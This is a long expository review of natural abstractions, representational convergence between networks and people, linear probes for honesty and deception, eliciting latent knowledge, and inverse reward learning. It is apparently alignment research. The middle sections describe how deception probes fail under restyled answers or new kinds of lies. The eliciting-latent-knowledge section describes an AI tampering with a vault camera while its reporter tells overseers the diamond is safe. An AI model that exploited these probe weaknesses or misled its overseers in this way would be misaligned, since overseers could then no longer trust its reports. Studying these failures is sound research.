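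In the case of goals, Alice is a person and Bob is an AI. The result is encouraging because the demanding condition applies to the human concept, and the AI has to meet only a weak one. If "healthy fish" is a natural latent over some parts of a lake, then any AI whose latents explain how those parts are related has the information needed to compute it. The theorem assumes that the person and the AI divide the world into the same two parts, that they make the same predictions about those parts, and that both sets of latents mediate between the parts.

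Requiring an AI and a person to agree on predictions is demanding when the AI knows more than the person. They can disagree about other things, but they must agree about $X_1$ and $X_2$. For instance, the lake's owner would disagree with the AI about what the chemical in plan B would do to the fish.

The theorem also does not establish how hard the concept would be to extract. Bob's latent could be $X_1$ itself, which amounts to a raw recording of half the scene. Alice's concept is a function of that recording, but few people would say that the recording contains the concept in usable form, and a simple probe might well miss it. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition, which they do not prove, is that a trained system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel is pushed to store the natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that mediates.

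Sometimes no natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that shared value. How often these conditions hold in the world is an empirical question. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results, but criticised the research's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Wentworth accepted that some of his key claims still lacked theoretical support.

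### Do networks agree with one another?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known empirical case for convergence. It proposes that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text.

Huh and colleagues' test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images with the closest activations in a vision model. They then found the ten captions closest to that image's caption in a language model, and counted how many of the ten neighbours the two lists shared. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. Better language models tended to overlap more with vision models, which the researchers took as a sign of convergence. The overlap was still modest. *Back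 into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one standard pair of models, or an average of between one and two shared neighbours out of ten.

Part of the apparent trend may come from how researchers measure similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two measurement problems that can make larger models look more alike than they are. Some measures give higher scores to wider networks even when the activations are random. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to get a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that each image had the wrong one, and repeating the whole analysis to find the score expected by chance.

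They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the full tables of similarities between items, and its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

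Koepke and colleagues doubted that even the models' agreement on nearest neighbours extended beyond broad categories. In a collection of only 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Two models can both group a picture of a car with the other cars simply because there are few cars. With millions of images, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

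Even at this fine scale, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Image and text models kept their agreement when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. They therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions closed only some of the gap, and the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

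The trend with capability also looks weaker in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the recent ones did not continue Huh and colleagues' trend on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, though they partly continued it on two older benchmarks of language prediction and common sense.

Two later papers dispute what these results mean. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It compares models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The overlap between two models' trees also rose with capability,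 but it weakened when the lengths of the links had to match too. The paper concludes that models converge on relations at both local and global scales, and much less on distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that this global measure largely reflected local structure. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared in the pairs they studied. They also questioned the correction that had removed the trend in CKA. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict that drop from each model alone. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

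Shi's group and Koepke's group disagree less about the large collections than their papers' titles suggest. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million lie much closer together than the ten nearest out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues would agree, and their point is that image models don't match text models at that finer scale, while models of the same kind do match each other.

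For a developer choosing a goal, most of the difficulty comes from fine distinctions between concepts. "Healthy fish" and "fish that look healthy in photographs", for example, usually apply to the same animals. Two models could classify exactly the same scenes as involving fish and still distinguish these two concepts differently, and a comparison of their broad categories would not reveal the difference.

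*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to the whole method. It argues that correlation cannot settle what a representation is about. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. In CoinRun's training levels, a variable that tracked the coin and the wall beside it could have meant "coin", "wall" or "coin or wall". A variable in a second network trained on the same levels might have correlated perfectly with the first, but that would not have shown which of the three either variable meant. Networks that learn from much of the same internet may share misleading coincidences like this, as well as any real structure of the world.

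### Do networks agree with people?

Psychologists can map someone's concepts by showing them three items, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and asking which is the odd one out. An algorithm can then use enough of these answers to place all the items in a space where similar ones lie close together. One dataset has 4.7 million such judgments on 1,854 objects, from 12,340 people.

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) collected comparable judgments from 77 open models. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 of the objects, in the form "which of these two is more like the third?". They then rotated and scaled each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

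Larger models generally matched people better ($r = 0.45$ with parameter count), but the strongest predictor was instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. GPT-5.4 did worse than some open models with much lower benchmark scores, so general ability did not guarantee a good match. FastText did surprisingly well, though it is a simple older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Models agreed with people more on concrete objects and typical members of a category, and less on words with several meanings. They also agreed more on furniture and containers than on animals and food.

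These maps come from the models' answers, not their activations. A model's ability to reproduce human similarity judgments is some evidence that it shares a concept with people, but the maps don't show that any single internal variable corresponds to that concept.

The match between models' concepts and people's looks weaker when researchers examine the models' internals. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared the internal vectors of more than 40 language models with classic psychology data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. They grouped each model's vectors into clusters and scored how well these matched the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model by current standards, reached 0.60.

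People also find some members of a category more typical than others, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured typicality in models from static embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to words before it considers context. For most models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2. These correlations test a model's vocabulary more than its later processing. Still, the result resembles the one for images and text, where agreement was fair on categories but poor within them.

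*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models matched people fairly well in their direct judgments of sentences, but much less well in the pattern of similarities across sentences. For a Llama model, the correlation with people on that pattern was 0.32 for idioms and 0.007 for sarcasm. Someone who tested only the model's answers would have overestimated its similarity to people.

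### From objects to values

Most of this evidence concerns physical objects such as banjos, but few goals worth giving an advanced AI are about objects like these. The claim that human values are made of natural concepts has a weaker and a stronger form, which need different support.

In the weaker form, values are functions whose inputs are natural concepts. A person might care about their friends' health and freedom, and each of these could be a natural latent even if the weight given to each is unique to that person. This would solve much of the pointers problem, which is about the inputs to values. In the stronger form, "what this person values" is itself a natural concept, which an AI would come to represent as it learns about people. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* describes the research programme ending with researchers finding the parts of an AI that act like a utility function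 and replacing them with "user values" expressed in the AI's existing concepts. That outcome requires something close to the stronger form.

The best argument for both forms is that people's values affect what they do. A system that predicts human text or behaviour has to anticipate what will make someone angry, grateful or ashamed, and it would predict badly without some representation of what people care about. The same reasoning applies to concepts that began as arbitrary conventions. Any good model of a city needs the concept of money because so many people act on it, even though no physical property defines money. Concepts such as fairness and consent could be natural in the same way.

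Studdiford and colleagues provide a little evidence in this direction by repeating their analysis with 213 words for emotions, which are abstract and much closer to values than furniture is. Instruction tuning again predicted a better fit to people, as did some measures of a network's width. So the same factors seem to make a model more human-like about both objects and emotions. However, this doesn't show that models fit people equally well in both domains. A model can also group emotion words as people do, placing "grief" next to "sorrow", and still misjudge whether a particular widow is grieving.

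Other findings suggest the opposite. Models agreed with people less on abstract concepts and on concepts with many meanings, and words like "good" and "well" are both abstract and have many meanings. Hard questions about values also tend to depend on fine distinctions, such as whether someone agreed freely or under pressure, and models and people share the finer structure of concepts least. Wentworth's short summary of the hypothesis covers "most human concepts", so values could be among the exceptions.

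The definition of a natural latent also suggests that a latent can include errors shared by all parts of the data. Suppose researchers ask a million people whether they approve of various outcomes, then split the answers at random into two halves. For an outcome that 70% approve of, each half would estimate that share with a standard error of less than 0.1 percentage points, far better than the halves of the coin flips. The approval rate is an excellent natural latent by this test, but it is also a proxy. If people judged the outcomes from pictures that left out the mass graves, as in Wentworth's example, both halves of the sample would make the same mistake.

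A different choice of parts might help. If $X_1$ were a person's medical records and $X_2$ how they spend their time with friends, a mistake in one would be less likely to recur in the other, and whatever linked them would more plausibly be well-being. But each part alone would have to determine the latent, and the two can suggest very different levels of well-being, as with a cheerful person who has a serious illness. Splitting by culture instead of at random raises a similar problem, because the halves might then support different answers about, say, duties to parents. The theorem does not help choose among these splits, because it assumes that both agents already agree on one.

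These objections are less convincing against the weaker form of the claim than against the stronger one. A network may well represent illness, friendship and pain in ways that people can recognise, even if it has no single variable for a good life. Developers could then use those representations as inputs for a goal, but would still have to learn from people how to combine them.

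## Finding a concept in a network and testing that it is the right one

If a network represents illness, friendship or truth, a developer still has to find that representation among thousands of activations and check that it is the one they meant. Researchers have good methods for finding candidate representations, but checking these representations is harder. Most work on checking concerns truth and honesty, because true and false statements are much easier to label than good and bad lives.

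### Three ways to find a direction

The usual tool is a linear probe, which turns the weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ of the activations at one layer into a probability:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the sum is 2, for example, the estimated probability that the concept is present is 0.88. Researchers label each training example $y_i = 1$ if the concept is present and $y_i = 0$ if it is absent, and choose the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

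$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(h_i) + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p(h_i)) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term keeps the probe's weights small so that it relies less on chance patterns in the sample. The network's own weights do not change. Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random example with the concept than to a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

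Researchers keep probes simple because a large one could learn to compute a concept from the activations even if the network itself does not. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give another reason to prefer linear probes. They prove that if two models always produce the same output scores, their last hidden layers differ, under mild conditions, only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A linear probe on one model therefore has an exact counterpart on the other. A rule such as "read only the 40th activation" may have no counterpart, so its success could depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. However, linear probes can miss a concept that the network represents. On a task about agreement between separate pieces of text, a slightly richer quadratic probe beat linear ones by 17 to 20 points of AUROC.

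A second method is to average. Researchers run the model on inputs with and without the concept, and subtract one mean from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The direction $v$ contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. Suppose one activation is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, while another tracks sentence length and averages 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. The difference in means is then $(2, 2)$, which gives length as much weight as truth. A fitted probe would rely more on the first activation, because that activation separates the examples without error.

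Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels. In its simplest form, the autoencoder computes the strength of each feature as $a_i = \max(0,\, e_i \cdot h + b_i)$, a linear reading with a cut-off at zero. Training adjusts the directions $d_i$ and $e_i$ to minimise $\lVert h - \sum_i a_i d_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$, so that a few active features closely reproduce the activations $h$. Someone looking for "pain" would then compare texts with and without pain and pick the feature that best separates them. But the autoencoder may have split the concept across several features or learned none for it.

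All three methods produce a candidate. Four tests, roughly in order of strength, can show how good it is:

1. The concept can be read out. A probe tells inputs with the concept from inputs without it.
2. Changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in the way the concept predicts.
3. The reading still works on inputs unlike those used to find it.
4. The reading follows the concept the developer meant, even where a close correlate gives a different answer.

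### Reading a concept out

Probes pass the first test so easily that passing it is weak evidence that they have found the right concept. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five language models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one copy on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible but wrong ones. A linear probe separated the two copies' activations with an AUROC of 1.000 in four of the models and 0.9997 in the fifth. Before fine-tuning, the best probes had scored only 0.72 to 0.84.

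This probe may be detecting traces of fine-tuning rather than dishonesty. Zolfaghari also fine-tuned pairs of copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could separate the copies in those pairs too, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning therefore leaves a trace in the activations whatever the training data. Zolfaghari argues that this trace is largely separate from the honesty signal, because the two directions barely overlap. The low overlap may be weaker evidence than it seems, because each pair of copies could have its own trace. The direction that separates the control pair therefore need not resemble the one that separates the honest copy from the dishonest copy.

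### Changing the concept

A network can also contain information that does not control its behaviour, such as the high value that the CoinRun critic assigns to the end wall. To find out whether a representation affects a network's behaviour, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports many such experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. The method finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. It measures how a small change to the activations at layer $\ell$ and text position $t$ would alter the final layer at that position and later ones, and averages the result over a thousand texts:

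$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \geq t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final layer into word scores gives one direction per word. Each direction shows how activations at layer $\ell$ tend to make the model say that word, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens. $J_\ell$ is averaged over many texts because the effect measured in a single text would also reflect how the model was using the concept there.

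To test a concept, they swap it for another. If $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the strengths of the directions $v_s$ for "spider" and $v_t$ for "ant", the new activations are

$$h' = h + (c_t - c_s)(v_s - v_t)$$

The swap exchanges the two strengths and leaves everything else unchanged. When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the lens showed it at intermediate layers. After the swap, the model answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

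The direction for "spider" might have contained some of the direction for "8", so swapping the animals could have changed the answer directly. To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

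They then applied the same test to ordinary probes made by subtracting means. They split each probe's direction into a part that the lens could express in words, which held only about 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the first part fixed while swapping the remainder, the figure fell to 6%. So a probe can be accurate even though most of what it reads has little effect on the reasoning being tested.

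Whether a representation matters also depends on the task. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks, so its readings could not be used to tell which tasks depended on that representation.

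This seriously complicates grounding a goal in such a representation. A developer might find a direction for "well-being", change it, and see the model's answers about well-being change as predicted. But the model's choices could still depend on a different representation, as its Spanish prose did.

A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When the model wrote text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, although the lens showed no number of characters. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and the number appeared in the lens. The model used the line length both times, but the lens showed it only when the model had to report it or reason with it. The lens also covers only concepts whose name is a single token in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete.

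Crude interventions can be inconclusive. Zolfaghari added the honesty direction to the honest copies' activations, at up to twice their typical size. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the rate of wrong answers from 53% to 80%, but a push of half that size in the opposite direction also raised it, to 78%. Many of the outputs Zolfaghari inspected were just a few characters repeated. Scoring answers by their similarity to right and wrong ones reveals little about such text, and Zolfaghari drew no causal conclusion.

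### New styles and new kinds of lie

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether probes for deception keep working when the inputs change. Four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give false answers. A probe read the activations at the end of each answer. On questions not used to train it, the probe scored at least 0.998 at every model size.

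Kumar then told the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each.

| Model size | AUROC, ordinary style | Average over eight styles | Worst style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.499 (pirate) |
| 4 billion | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.542 (robotic) |
| 12 billion | 1.000 | 0.609 | 0.566 (sarcastic) |
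| 27 billion | 0.993 | 0.485 | 0.429 (robotic) |

In the largest model, an instruction any user might give reduced a probe's accuracy from near-perfect to chance. According to Kumar, the probe had learned small differences in style between honest and deceptive answers. Larger models follow style instructions more closely, so these differences disappear.

Kumar then trained a new probe with answers in four of the styles added to its training data. On the other four, it scored 0.979 for the 4-billion model and 0.983 for the 27-billion model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the whole problem, but the study's figures don't quite support this. For the largest model, the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, a change Kumar lists among the limitations. At layer 34, a probe trained without any extra styles already averaged about 0.92 across all eight, so most of the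 recovery came with the change of layer. Both layers had given near-perfect scores on ordinary answers, so a developer could not have used those scores to predict which layer would work better on the restyled answers.

Probes had more trouble with new kinds of deception. Kumar compared three kinds: instructed lies, deception by a character in role-play, and answers that contradicted the model's own estimated belief. These are the scores for the 27-billion-parameter model.

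| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.15 is much worse than chance, and it means that the probe for instructed lies usually gave higher scores to answers that matched the model's beliefs than to answers that contradicted them. Retraining the probes at the layers that suited the new kind of deception did not help on average. However, the role-play probe in the 4-billion-parameter model did transfer, scoring 0.87 and 0.85 on the other two kinds. Overall, these results show no sign of a single direction for deception that a developer could find once and use everywhere.

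Zolfaghari's probes transferred almost perfectly to exam questions in subjects such as biology and philosophy, except in the smallest model, where the AUROC was 0.91. But on reworded versions of the kind of question they were trained on, their AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how a question is phrased, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a biology question shares less wording with the training questions than a paraphrase does.

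### The diamond and the camera

Even a probe that worked in every style and every subject might be reading the wrong concept. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make the classic argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where they imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI uses a predictor to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera. The predictor would have to represent the tampering somehow to forecast the picture correctly, so the developers train a second network to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?". This second network is called a "reporter", and a probe is a very small one.

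People supply the training answers for situations they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator uses the predictor's model of the world to find where the diamond is and puts that into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | What a viewer would believe |
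|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in front of the camera | No | No |
| A thief loops the camera's footage, then takes it | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers on a quiet night or during an open theft, so they have the same training loss on those cases. They differ on the looped footage, but people watching the video would get that case wrong. If the developers leave it out, the two losses stay equal, and if they include it with the label "yes", the human simulator has the lower loss. The owner of the lake has the same problem, because she can label only the cases in which she can tell from photographs how the fish are.

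Better labels give only limited help in ruling out the bad reporter, which copies what a human viewer would believe. A person could secretly tamper with the vault, using one of a hundred known software flaws, and then label the result correctly. A reporter that copied a casual viewer, who might not think of that flaw, would now make mistakes in training, but one that copied a viewer who checks all hundred flaws would not. Developers could also use AI assistants to teach people about new flaws, but the bad reporter could then copy a better-informed person. As long as the predictor knows something that people and their assistants do not, the good and bad reporters can agree on every example that anyone can label.

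The alternative is to make training favour the direct translator over the human simulator when both fit the data equally well. One could penalise complexity, since the human simulator needs a model of how a person reasons, while the direct translator only needs to translate a few concepts. But if the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, that translation could be more complex than the model of the person.

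One could instead reward reporters that answer from an early stage of the predictor's computation, before it has produced the video. The theft comes before the clues that might reveal it, so the honest answer should be available first. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief first rigs the camera and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can then compute that nobody will notice anything before it computes whether the diamond is stolen, so a reporter rewarded for using early computation can still answer that the diamond is safe.

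Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with details of the predictor's state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a human simulator uses those details as random numbers to pick one of the situations a viewer would consider possible, then describes that situation.

These are worst-case arguments, so they show only that each strategy could fail. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, and they thought penalizing computation time might still work with the right data.

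A linear probe may still have the problem, even though it is far too small to simulate a person. A language model learns from text written by people who often believe false things, and to predict that text well it probably has to represent what they believe. If so, a probe could find the direction for "people believe this" instead of the direction for "this is true".

### Looking for truth without labels

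If human labels cause the trouble, one could try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, made the best-known attempt, called contrast-consistent search. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote each one twice, with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and with the answer "No" ($x^-$). They subtracted the average activations of each group, so that a probe could not simply detect the last word. Then they fitted a linear probe $p$ to minimise, on average over the questions,

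$$\big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. The second requires one of them to be close to 0, because otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for every statement. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have this structure.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The loss does not determine which side means "true", so the researchers chose whichever gave the higher accuracy. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe therefore seemed to recover information in the model that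 its answers did not reflect.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of a question can give zero loss, so the loss does not single out truth. Let $g$ be such a property, such as whether the question contains the letter k, with $g = 1$ for yes and $g = 0$ for no. Let $p(x^+) = g$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - g$. The first term is then $[g - (1 - (1 - g))]^2 = 0$, and the second is also 0 because either $g$ or $1 - g$ is 0.

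The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and randomly added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference in the activations, the one between "Yes" and "No", and that the method works only if the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

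Another experiment is closer to the diamond example. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her opinion, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. The prompt encouraged this by claiming that everyone always copies Alice's answers, so a model that continues text would reasonably predict that the next speaker copies her too. Still, the result shows how a probe meant to detect truth can instead detect what some person thinks. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated unsupervised methods to have the same problem.

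### What the honesty probes of 2026 read

A probe trained on labelled examples can also learn something that only correlates with the label. Of the answers that Kumar labelled deceptive, between 29% and 41% were correct, because the model had failed to lie when told to. Kumar's probe separated both these correct answers and the real lies from the honest answers almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000. A probe for false statements should have scored these correct answers lower than the lies, so Kumar's had apparently learned to detect that the model had been told to deceive. That could still be useful in a monitor, and one might call it an intention to deceive. But a system whose goal was a low reading on this probe could meet that goal by giving false answers without being told to.

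Zolfaghari raises a different doubt about what a probe for dishonesty detects. Separating a model that learned wrong answers from one that learned right answers does not show that the dishonest model still knows the truth and suppresses it. Training on wrong answers may have rearranged the activations around the trained distinction and left no competing true belief. Showing that a true belief remained would require recovering the correct answers from the dishonest model's activations, which is harder than recognising that its answers are wrong.

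### Which tests current methods pass

Current methods can read the concept of honesty out of a network, but they do not pass the other tests for it. There is good evidence that representations of concrete concepts, such as animals and countries, affect behaviour, though even this depends on the task. Probes can work on new writing styles if their training data are varied and the layer is well chosen, but they do not work reliably on new kinds of deception.

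None of the methods has passed the test of distinguishing the intended concept from its close correlates. Researchers can rule out a correlate only after they have thought of it and built cases where it disagrees with the truth, as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice. They can do this for the beliefs of a poorly informed person by withholding facts from that person, but not for the beliefs of the best-informed people, because nobody could supply the correct label when those people are wrong. Any remaining gap between the concept and the reading would matter more if developers used the reading as a reward, because the reading would then be subject to Goodhart's law.

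## Learning human values in terms of named concepts

Even if a network represents illness, friendship and pain in ways that people recognise, someone still has to decide how much each should count in a goal. People find these weights hard to state, so researchers try to infer them from what people do or which outcomes they prefer, but many goals usually fit the same behaviour. Several methods narrow the choice by making the goal a function of concepts that people have named or can inspect. These concepts may belong to the person, to the learning system, or to a separate model that scores the system, and each arrangement has its own weaknesses.

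### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and works back to a reward function that would explain it. In its simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state $s$:

$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

Here, a feature is any quantity computed from the state, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop, not a direction in a network's activations. Designers choose the features $\phi_i$, and the algorithm fits the weights $\theta_i$.

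People make mistakes, so a common model of behaviour gives every possible path $\tau$ some probability, with higher probability for paths with a higher total reward $R(\tau)$:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person acts on their preferences. If $\beta = 1$ and the person chooses between two paths with rewards of 2 and 1, they take the better one about 73% of the time. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the observed paths most probable.

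The formula also implies that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's rewards, because different rewards can predict the same behaviour. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the prediction at 73%. Halving both rewards and doubling $\beta$ also leaves it unchanged, so a careless person with strong preferences looks the same as a careful person with weak ones. A more serious problem arises if the laptop always stands at the window. Every path is then as far from the laptop as from the window, so weights of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5 on the two distances predict the same behaviour. Once someone moves the laptop, these weights can predict different behaviour.

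*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that this kind of ambiguity often remains even with infinite data. According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), researchers commonly resolve it by adding an assumption, such as the formula for $P(\tau)$ above. But that formula does not distinguish the laptop from the window, and it may be wrong about how people make mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) worked out how far real behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem either.

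### Teaching a robot the missing feature

A person may also care about something that the designers left off the list of features. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) describes a method that lets people add the missing feature. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm aside. If none of the robot's features concerns the laptop, no choice of weights explains the push. The robot detects this by estimating $\beta$ from the push. A low value means that the push looks random given the robot's features. If $\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot asks to learn a new feature before it changes any weights.

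The person teaches the feature with "feature traces". She places the arm above the laptop, where the feature should be close to 1, and moves it away until the feature should be close to 0. A small neural network $\phi$ then learns to give each state in a trace a higher value than the states after it, using

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

for the probability that the feature is stronger in $s$ than in $s'$. A trace of 39 states, the average in one of the experiments, contains 741 such pairs, so ten traces provide several thousand comparisons. Only then does the robot return to the original push and update its weights:

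$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ adds up each feature along a path, $\tau$ is the path the robot had planned, $\tau_H$ is the path after the push, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The weights act as penalties. The push lowered the total for "near the laptop", so the penalty on that feature goes up.

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with IRL that learned a reward from full demonstrations. The IRL method used a neural network that received the raw positions and the features the robot already had. They tested both methods on 10,000 arm positions, many far from the training data. The rewards built on a taught feature were closer to the true rewards at every amount of data and, unlike those learned from demonstrations, kept improving with more data.

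In a user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. Rewards built on these features also beat IRL trained on expert demonstrations given on the real arm, although an expert supplied the pushes that set the rewards' weights.

Here the person supplies the concept, and the robot stores it in a network trained for that purpose. This works for "near the laptop", but Bobu and colleagues note that someone who cares about something as abstract as comfort may not know how to teach it. They also told participants which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify what the robot is missing. Even when people taught features directly, the network picked up spurious correlations between the arm's positions and its orientation if it received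 both, so the researchers had to train each feature on one or the other.

The group's follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), adds a version in which people teach every feature first and then demonstrate how to combine them. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model and verbal instructions to resolve ambiguity in demonstrations, which requires less effort from the person than guiding a robot arm by hand.

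### Inferring what the person knows

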